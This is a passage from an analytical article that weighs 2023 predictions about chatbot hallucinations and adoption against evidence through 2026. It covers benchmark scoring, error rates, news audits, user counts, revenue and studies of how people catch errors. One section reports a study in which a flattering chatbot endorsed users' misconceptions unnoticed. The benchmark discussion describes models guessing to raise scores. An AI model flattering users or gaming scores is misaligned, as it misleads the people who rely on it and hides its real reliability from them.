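which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points for 90%. With a 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because it expects to lose 0.6.

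Penalties can also reverse a ranking. On the test of short factual questions described earlier, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 26 = −4. Both scores are lower than the 0 that either model would have got by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state penalties for wrong answers in their instructions, so that models can adjust their caution accordingly. They doubt that a few separate hallucination tests would help much while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still score higher by guessing when its search finds nothing.

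This account weakens the strongest sceptical claim, that hallucination is inevitable. Some questions will always be beyond a model's ability, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the model can abstain from answering them. They also suggest that it may be easier for a small model to abstain when it should. A model with no Māori can decline any question in that language, while one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

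The argument about incentives rests on scoring rules and statistical theory, and doesn't show how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer trained and tested it under different rules. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming benchmarks takes some of the blame off AI companies, which decide what to reward in training.

### Error rates on factual questions

Testers have changed their questions as models improved, so it is hard to follow a single error rate from 2023 to 2026. In 2023, for example, testers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's programming answers, a figure that can't be compared directly with a later score on trivia.

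SimpleQA is the test on which o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did so badly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and about 3% of the test items are faulty. The two models' scores measure what they could recall without looking anything up. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some models got close to 100% on SimpleQA, presumably by using web search.

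The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a harder test of recall in November 2025, covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%, but the model answered 57% of the questions correctly. It got 86% of the other 43% wrong, or about 37% of all questions.

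The table below applies the same calculation to other models, using the published figures. The last two columns give the score out of 100, first with the test's own penalty of 1 point per wrong answer and then with a penalty of 3 points.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original, May 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
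| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original, May 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in autumn 2026, but it gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. People might prefer Fable if they can check its answers, but should otherwise prefer Carbon. However, neither model faced a 3-point penalty, and both might have abstained more often if told about one.

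Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement between the two halves of the table. Progress was also rapid on the original version, where GPT-5.5 scored 20 and GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the gains, because across 86 models the scores on published and secret questions were nearly identical.

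A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a chatbot that declines most questions is a poor product. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. This means it gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it didn't get right, which fits the suggestion that a small model can detect the limits of its knowledge.

The timing also fits the argument that the way models are scored affects how they behave, since these gains came after the introduction of a prominent test that penalizes guessing. But the timing is not enough to conclude that the test caused the gains, because models improved in many other ways over the same months and some buyers were surely asking for fewer errors.

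### News, documents and repeated questions

People don't usually ask chatbots trivia questions with web search turned off. The largest study of a more ordinary use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. All four could search the web. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

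That figure overstates the share of false answers because it includes poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, according to the EBU's press release. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

The BBC had run a similar study earlier. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's part of the work fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU report. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its 2025 results when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers, Advanced Television reported in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results predate the large gains in recall during 2026 and may be a poor guide to current products.

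More recent audits still found errors, though they give less idea of how common the errors are. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Search can only help if the chatbot finds the right page and relies on it over the wrong ones. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, found that chatbots could also get the facts right but present them in ways that lent credibility to conspiracy theories, a weakness that a factual test would miss.

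Supplying all the relevant information doesn't remove errors either. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a known record of an artificial world. In its command-line tests, models that reason at length before answering hallucinated between 5.9% and 21.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% to 56.5% for other models. Some of that difference may be because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. Most models did worst at recognizing questions they had no way to answer. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, hallucinated on 73.1% of these. Extra reasoning mostly seemed to help models find facts and work out causes, but not recognize when they couldn't answer.

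Models sometimes get even easy questions wrong if a tester asks them often enough. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas 2026) reported that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. The share of individual answers it got wrong may be lower than 7.6%, because a single wrong answer fails the whole question. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right ten times in a row only about 90% of the time, if its errors are independent. The test is stricter than a person who asks once needs, but it suits a business that will ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times.

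### Errors per answer and errors in total

A falling error rate doesn't imply fewer errors overall, because people ask chatbots more questions. The share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Reuters Institute's international survey, an increase of 43%, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). If each user asked as many questions as before, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to keep the total number of errors from rising. Between the two BBC studies, it fell by 27%, from 51% to 37%. This is only a rough comparison, because the periods don't match exactly and users may well ask more questions each year. But it shows how a supplier could truthfully report a large improvement while the public received as many bad answers about the news as before.

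Both the error rate and the total number of errors matter to the forecasts. The rate affects whether a given user has reason to leave, while the total affects the damage that Marcus warned about and the number of embarrassing cases for newspapers to report.

Chatbots' accuracy may also have improved faster than their calibration. Artificial Analysis's recall test rewards a model for abstaining when it would have been wrong, which requires some estimate of its own confidence, but the test doesn't measure calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that suppliers' public reports don't provide that measurement either, so outsiders have little evidence on whether chatbots' stated confidence has become more trustworthy. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's own benchmark, blamed a "confidence problem".

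### Who came closer

The sceptics were right that errors would persist. Sutskever expected hallucination to disappear, but it has not, and Daniela Amodei's modest statement that there would be "some rate" of error has held up well. Bender was also right if "fixable" means free of errors, although that is a demanding standard and she had allowed for improvement.

Altman had predicted that hallucination would be a much smaller problem by June 2025. There had been real progress by then, but o4-mini, which OpenAI had released only that spring, was getting three in four SimpleQA questions wrong. The larger gains in recall came in 2026, so Altman was more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing. He was also wrong that people would stop talking about hallucination, which OpenAI itself called "stubbornly hard to fully solve" in September 2025.

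Whether Suleyman's forecast for 2025 came true depends on the test. The news study's rate of major accuracy problems was 20%, exactly the threshold that Marcus attributed to him, and its rate for all significant problems was more than twice as high. The phrase "largely eliminated" does not fit either rate well.

LeCun correctly expected errors to continue, but his formula explains them poorly. It ties the risk of error to the length of the answer, while some of the worst results come from short questions about facts that a model doesn't know. His exception for a "major redesign" makes his prediction hard to judge conclusively, since one could argue that long reasoning, search and checking amount to one. But models can use all three while still writing one token at a time, so it seems more natural to count their success against him.

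The optimists were closer to right about whether suppliers could reduce errors. By late 2026, the rate of false answers depended partly on how willing a supplier was to let its model decline to answer. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1. That gap partly reflects differences in the models' knowledge, but also the suppliers' choices about what customers will tolerate.

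## How many people use chatbots

The largest gains in accuracy came in 2026, but ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users by February of that year, so people had adopted it while it still made many mistakes. If the user figures are roughly right, they are strong evidence against the predicted stall. However, most of the figures come from OpenAI, which counts accounts and browsers rather than people and has an incentive to report a large total.

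### ChatGPT's weekly users since 2023

OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's user numbers irregularly, often alongside other news. In August 2024 it claimed more than 200 million weekly active users, double the figure from the previous November (Willison, *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, 2024). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gave 700 million as of July 2025. On July 31, 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported the company's announcement that it had more than 1 billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives figures for several dates in between. At its developer conference in September, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

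| Date | Weekly active users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Willison |
| February 2025 | 400 million | TNW |
| July 2025 | 700 million | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | TNW |
| February 2026 | 900 million | TNW |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | BNN Bloomberg |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Radar Digital |

Growth sped up in the first half of 2025, slowed, and then apparently jumped. ChatGPT added about 60 million weekly users a month between February and July 2025, about 25 million a month over the following year, and about 100 million a month between the end of July and the end of September 2026. The release of GPT-6 that September, which was warmly received, may explain some of the jump. Rounding may also explain some of it, since most of these figures are given as "more than" some number, as may a change in what OpenAI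 counts. In early December, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) still gave a total of about 1.2 billion, so it's unclear how much the total grew during the autumn.

### Accounts, browsers and people

A service counts an account or device as a weekly active user if it used the service at least once that week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active in its charts only if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Those charts leave out people under 18, and the headline totals may follow somewhat different rules.

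In December 2026, social media users revived a footnote from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics. In the footnote, the researchers explained that they count logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie (a small file that lets a website recognize a returning visitor). They acknowledged that this can produce a total higher than the number of people. Someone with a personal account and a work account who also asks a question on a borrowed laptop without logging in counts as three users. If that person deletes the laptop's cookies and asks another question the same week, they count as four.

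Some people also have a reason to open several accounts, such as getting around the limits on free messages. The numbers could also be too low, since a family that shares one account counts as a single user. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the numbers and no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people they represent.

Even a very large share of duplicates wouldn't mean that growth had stalled. If half of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 600 million people would remain, six times the total for November 2023. Duplicates would have to make up about 92% of the current total to cancel out all the growth since then, even if the 2023 total contained none. They matter more for a claim like "one in seven people on Earth uses ChatGPT every week", which is accurate only if the 1.2 billion are all different people.

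Duplicates could also distort growth over a few months. Radar Digital pointed out that it is unclear when OpenAI's public figures began to include people who don't log in. If this change happened between two announcements, some of the growth between them came from the new method. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the total, which it has quoted to advertisers.

A weekly count of users is stricter than a monthly one, since someone who opens ChatGPT once a month would appear in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* calls the choice of a weekly figure "curious", because most large consumer products report monthly users. The article's only other example of a large product with a weekly figure is Apple's App Store, which had 813 million weekly visitors according to a June 2025 report, about as many as ChatGPT had that October.

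### Surveys, app estimates and search results

Surveys count people, so they avoid the problem of duplicates. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, reported in June 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, which is roughly 130 million people. In the European Union, about a third of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. However, some respondents forget what they used or don't know whether a program counts as a chatbot, and those who say yes may include people who try one twice a year. These two surveys can't confirm a worldwide total of 1.2 billion for one product, but they do show that chatbot use has spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

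In June, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that the market research firm Sensor Tower had used app data to estimate that ChatGPT was the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users. That is close to OpenAI's own total of about a billion weekly users at the end of July. A monthly count includes more people than a weekly one, but Sensor Tower's estimate leaves out people who use ChatGPT only through its website, so the two differences partly offset each other. TechSpot also noted that public feeling about AI was getting worse.

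Counts of chatbot users should exclude people who see the AI answers that search engines now place above their results. Google said in July 2025 that its version, AI Overviews, had more than 2 billion monthly users, far more than ChatGPT had. But those people got AI answers whether they wanted them or not, and could avoid them only by scrolling past or changing search engines. Their number is therefore little evidence of whether errors drive people away. ChatGPT's total is a better test of the forecasts because its users have to open the program and type a question, and can stop at any time, although some surely use it because an employer or a teacher expects them to. Search answers are more relevant to Marcus's other prediction, that unreliable models would spread misinformation, because they can mislead readers who didn't choose to see them.

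### The summer of 2023 and the late billion

ChatGPT's usage figures have twice looked like the start of a stall. The first time, visits to its website fell by about 10% in June 2023, by about the same amount in July, and slightly in August, according to estimates by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. These were the first declines since the launch. That August, Marcus cited a news report of falling use as part of his evidence that customers might lose heart.

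The most likely explanation for the decline in website traffic is the school holidays. Students were heavy users, and if their holidays caused the decline, traffic should have recovered in the autumn, whereas disappointed customers would have stayed away. Traffic did recover, and OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November. Some visitors may also have moved from the website to the iPhone app, which was released in May. The decline Marcus relied on was real, but a few weeks of data weren't enough to tell whether users were on holiday or had lost interest.

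In the second case, OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late. The total kept rising in those months, but more slowly than before. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information, gave two reasons for the delay. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were drawing users away, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 after a difficult development, drew many complaints. Growth in weekly users slowed after its release.

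This is some evidence that users react to quality, but the article attributes the complaints to the experience of using GPT-5 and doesn't single out false answers. People who moved to Gemini or Claude were still using a chatbot that makes mistakes, so ChatGPT's growth could slow while overall chatbot use kept growing.

### How often people use ChatGPT, and who pays

OpenAI studied a 0.1% sample of ChatGPT accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first, and had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task that OpenAI distinguishes. These figures suggest that the total number of users isn't large merely because new people keep replacing those who find ChatGPT unreliable and leave.

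The number of messages is stronger evidence than the number of tasks a person has ever tried, which can only go up. OpenAI left out accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, so people who signed up and never started don't lower the average. The data end on May 31, 2026, so only accounts opened by about the end of November 2025 were old enough to contribute to the six-month figure. Still, if errors usually put people off after a few months, the average user should be sending fewer messages by six months.

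Far fewer people pay for chatbots than use them. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, Search Engine Land reported. In December OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, but Faisal pointed out that this figure includes business plans, unlike the 50 million. Adding the business users to February's figure gives about 59 million, so the increase was closer to 70% than to the doubling headlines described, assuming that OpenAI counted business users the same way both times. Weekly users grew by about a third over the same months.

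About one in twelve weekly users now pays for a subscription. A wrong answer wastes free users' time and may harm them, but they have no subscription to cancel, so their continued use is weaker evidence that they value the product. Subscribers have an obvious reason to leave if the errors outweigh the benefits, and their number has grown faster than the total number of weekly users.

### What people ask for

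Marcus and nostalgebraist both expected chatbots to remain useful for a few kinds of work, mostly code and marketing copy. The best evidence on this comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who used software to classify messages from adults on consumer plans so that no researcher had to read them. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025.

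Practical guidance made up 28.3% of the messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Programming was a small share. Guidance and information, where an invented fact can do damage, together made up about half of all messages. In the 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues, about 15% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to its earlier model were questions. The two studies sorted messages differently and covered different customers, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people would use chatbots only for tasks where mistakes don't matter.

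The same study divided messages by purpose. About 49% were "asking", 40% were "doing", such as drafting a text or a plan, and 11% were "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play. OpenAI reported that asking was growing and that users rated it highly, although a high rating isn't evidence that an answer was right if the user can't spot errors.

Much of the growth also happened outside work. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%, though work messages also increased in number. Later data put the work share higher. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites a worldwide figure from OpenAI of 37.3%, and found 61.1% in its own sample of 37,845 Australian conversations. That sample comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations shared by consenting users, who may well differ from the average user. OpenAI's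 *2026Q1 update* (2026) reported that the balance between work and other uses was following past trends. It excluded Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which has probably taken over some of the technical work that people used to do in ChatGPT. All of OpenAI's percentages are for consumer accounts, so they understate how much of its business comes from work.

The pattern is similar in poorer countries, where ChatGPT has grown fastest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same title as the 2025 study, classified conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and health and wellness was a leading subject in all four. Smith had written in 2023 that nobody could trust medical advice from a machine that made things up, but people ask for it whether or not they trust the answers. Writing was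 the largest category of work conversations in every country, at between 28% and 42%, which is closer to what the sceptics expected.

### Revenue and valuation

The forecasters named several financial thresholds, and OpenAI has passed all but the largest.

| Threshold | Named by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $200 million in 2023 | OpenAI's projection, adopted by nostalgebraist as a test | About $2 billion, annualized |
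| Revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | The same | About $6 billion, annualized |
| Valuation of $29 billion | Marcus, who doubted that OpenAI could live up to it | $1.25 trillion in November 2026 |
| Revenue of $1 trillion a year for all generative AI | Marcus | About $50 billion for OpenAI, annualized, in November 2026 |

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, published the first two results in January 2026. Annualized revenue extends the revenue from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds what the company earned over the year. The projections were for whole years, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was high enough to show that it beat them. At an annualized $2 billion, OpenAI was taking in about $167 million a month, so it would have earned the projected $200 million in little more than a month. It then started 2024 at twice the rate it needed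 to meet that year's projection and kept growing.

The prediction about GPT-4 failed by nostalgebraist's own test, but the revenue doesn't show that businesses found fundamentally new uses for the model in its first year.

Marcus's thresholds are harder to interpret. According to Radar Digital, Reuters reported in November 2026 that investors had valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 43 times the $29 billion valuation that Marcus questioned. Investors may be expecting too much, as Marcus thought they were in 2023, but the new valuation is 25 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026, whereas the earlier one was about 1,000 times its revenue for 2022.

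Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The two companies' combined revenue was therefore about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate. This is roughly a tenth of Marcus's trillion dollars a year, but more than a hundred times his 2023 estimate for the whole field, which was in the hundreds of millions. His doubts about profit have held up better. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

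OpenAI's revenue has also stopped growing, at least for now. It ended November 2026 at an annualized rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. In October, OpenAI had reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. The annualized rate is an informal calculation, and OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

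The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" certain aspects of the model and preferred a rival for programming, and another found it almost unusable for really complex tasks. Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and work with. These complaints are about quality, but mostly not about invented facts. The timing also weakens this explanation, because revenue had already been flat for about six weeks when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17.

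Two flat months are too few to establish a stall, especially after a quarter in which Landymore put OpenAI's revenue growth at 50%. Google's newest model was gaining market share in late November, according to usage data cited by Forlini. If customers were giving up on chatbots because of errors, OpenAI's competitors should have been losing business too, since their models also make mistakes.

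## Why people use chatbots they know make mistakes

Many people keep using AI tools they don't trust. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 46% of programmers said they didn't trust the accuracy of these tools, up from 31% a year earlier, yet 84% used them or planned to. Many programmers kept using the tools after noticing errors, contrary to what the forecasts of a stall assumed. They may have judged sensibly that the answers are worth the risk. Or they may know that chatbots make mistakes but miss most of the mistakes in the answers they get.

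### When an unreliable answer is worth having

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a person can gain from a chatbot that is often wrong. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and saves $v$ minutes if it is right. A wrong answer costs $L$ minutes if the user doesn't notice, and checking an answer takes $c$ minutes. If checks catch every error and the user can discard a wrong answer at no further cost, the average gain per answer is

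$$\text{unchecked: } pv-(1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{checked: } pv-c$$

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and saves 10 minutes when it is right, it saves an average of 8 minutes per answer. A user who spends 3 minutes checking each answer, and catches every error, gains 5 minutes per answer (8 − 3). A user who never checks also gains 5 minutes per answer if each unnoticed error wastes 15 minutes (8 − 3), but loses 4 minutes per answer if each one wastes 60 (8 − 12).

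With these numbers, checking an answer is worthwhile if an unnoticed error would waste more than 15 minutes. Giving up the chatbot is best only if an unnoticed error would waste more than 40 minutes and a check takes more than 8 minutes. Someone who knows that one answer in five is wrong can therefore have good reason to keep using the chatbot for most things. This fits the exceptions Marcus made for programmers and marketers.

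In this model, chatbots are worth using for drafts because a clumsy sentence does little harm and the writer will probably reread the text anyway. They are worth using for code because running it is a quick, though incomplete, test. ADTmag (2026) reported that programmers' main complaint about AI tools was output that was "almost right", which can run and still waste their time. Chatbots are least useful for facts that the user can't look up quickly. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes about using AI slowly, estimates that opening a source to check a figure takes about two minutes and reading around it perhaps ten. In the example above, the user would still save 6 minutes per answer with a two-minute check but would lose 2 minutes with a ten-minute check.

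Programmers seem to choose tasks for AI roughly in line with the model. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who use AI in their work use it to write code in areas they know well, and 61% use it to find bugs. Only 20% use it to release, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on, where a mistake can be expensive.

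They also attach conditions to their trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for important decisions too, and 12% didn't trust it for most tasks. So for nearly half of the programmers, trust depended on how easy the output was to check ($c$ in the model), and for about a third it depended on how bad a mistake would be ($L$).

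The model overstates the benefit of checked use because real checks miss some errors. If checks miss 39% of errors, the share that participants overlooked in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's programming answers, and each unnoticed error wastes 60 minutes, the average gain from checked use falls from 5 minutes to about 20 seconds. The model also includes only the user's own losses, but unchecked use can save the writer of a report time and still harm readers if the report contains an invented fact.

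### Whether people can spot a wrong answer

Reading an answer carefully is a poor way to check it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States to judge answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

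The participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one of each were picked at random, a participant who couldn't tell them apart would rate the right answer higher half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

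In a second experiment, the researchers had the models start with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording, and the data favored a real difference between each level and the next by more than 100 to 1. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was, a difference small enough to be chance.

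People can make good use of honest statements of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at judging which answers to believe. Participants' own answers in the multiple-choice part did not improve. People who doubt an answer don't necessarily know a better one, but outside an experiment they can look it up.

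The participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, but they were less gullible than that suggests. Most had no expert knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They also earned the same fixed payment however they answered, so following the model was a reasonable strategy. They could barely distinguish good answers from bad, which is stronger evidence of a problem than how often they followed the model.

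That evidence comes from older models and from questions chosen to include many hard ones, on which the models were wrong 37% to 50% of the time. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether people catch a larger or smaller share of them.

Agreeable chatbots can make errors harder to notice, because they repeat what the user already believes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on complex problems with one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. Their work improved significantly only with the chatbot that corrected them, but they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no flattery. If users can't tell a chatbot that misleads them from one that helps, they are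 unlikely to switch to the better one, though the experiment doesn't show that people prefer agreeable chatbots.

Overreliance means relying on a model more than its abilities justify. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it is hard to measure in ordinary conversations because answers can be partly right or a matter of opinion. Researchers therefore often use questions with clear answers or plant the errors themselves. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted misinformation into a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it influenced participants' finished work. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to skim a reply and paste in the whole text, while more careful users reviewed it and copied only the parts they needed. Some heavy users hesitated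 and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, which is quick but not an independent check, and they accepted its answer in the end.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Some participants rejected correct answers, so distrusting everything can lead to mistakes too. When the answer was wrong, digital literacy raised accuracy but familiarity with chatbots lowered it, so experience with them doesn't necessarily make people better at catching their errors.

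Knowing the subject makes the biggest difference in catching mistakes. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper he had written, and it replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper described poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It didn't measure memory or contain the figure 27%. The summary also got the year wrong. In an article about the incident that November, Illingworth wrote that he caught the false claim only because the paper was his. The summary was fluent, and the precise percentage made it look as if somebody had checked it.

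A single case doesn't show how often such errors happen, and the errors people miss go unreported. But the case illustrates why they are hard to catch. The author was the person best able to spot the error, but didn't need a summary. People mostly ask for summaries of things they haven't read, so they are least able to notice errors when a chatbot saves them the most time.

Illingworth thinks chatbots have improved a lot since then. They have almost stopped giving him invented references, but they now overstate what real sources found, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In one part of the study, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations. An exaggeration is harder to catch than an invented reference,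 because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists.

He also worries that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. Under the model above, this can be a sensible choice. Suppose an unnoticed error wastes 60 minutes, and accuracy rises from 80% to 96%. At 80%, a careful user checks every answer and gains an average of 5 minutes on each. At 96%, the user would gain 6.6 minutes by checking and 7.2 by not checking, and so stops checking. The user saves more time than before, but misses 4 errors in every 100 answers instead of none.

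### Trust and use in the same surveys

Surveys that measured both trust in chatbots and use of them in more than one year give little sign that use falls when trust falls, as it should if distrust made people leave.

| Who answered | Use | Trust, or a related attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, 2024 and 2025 | Use AI tools: 62%, then 79% | Trust their accuracy: 43%, then 33% |
| US adults, 2024 and 2026 | Use chatbots: 33%, then 49% | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: 59% both times |
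| Adults in six countries in 2025 and nine in 2026 | Used generative AI to get information in the past week: 24%, then 38% | Comfortable with news made entirely by AI: 12% both times |

Programmers are the best test, because Stack Overflow asked them directly about accuracy. In a single year, their trust in AI tools fell by 10 percentage points (Rowe, *Survey*, 2025), while their use of them rose by 17 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Favorable views of the tools also fell, from 72% to 60%, then recovered slightly to 62% in 2026.

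These figures are imperfect because programmers choose whether to take the survey and because Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2025. It replaced a yes-or-no question with one about frequency, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Somebody who used a tool occasionally might have answered "no" to the old question but counted as a user under the new one. That could account for part of the 17-point rise in use, but it wouldn't turn a fall into a rise that large.

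Stack Overflow's figures for trust in AI tools, 31% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, are not comparable, although the company reported them as a dramatic recovery. In 2025 it asked people how much they trusted the tools, and in 2026 it asked under what conditions they trusted them. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, and many of them might have said in 2025 that they distrusted it.

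The surveys of the general public asked less relevant questions about trust. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked 5,119 US adults about companies' responsibility, but a person can think a company is irresponsible and still think its chatbot gives good answers. Still, chatbot use rose by half while attitudes about companies' responsibility did not change. The share of US adults who said they used ChatGPT grew from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. The true increase in chatbot use may be larger than the table shows, because Pew used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes those who tried one once and gave up.

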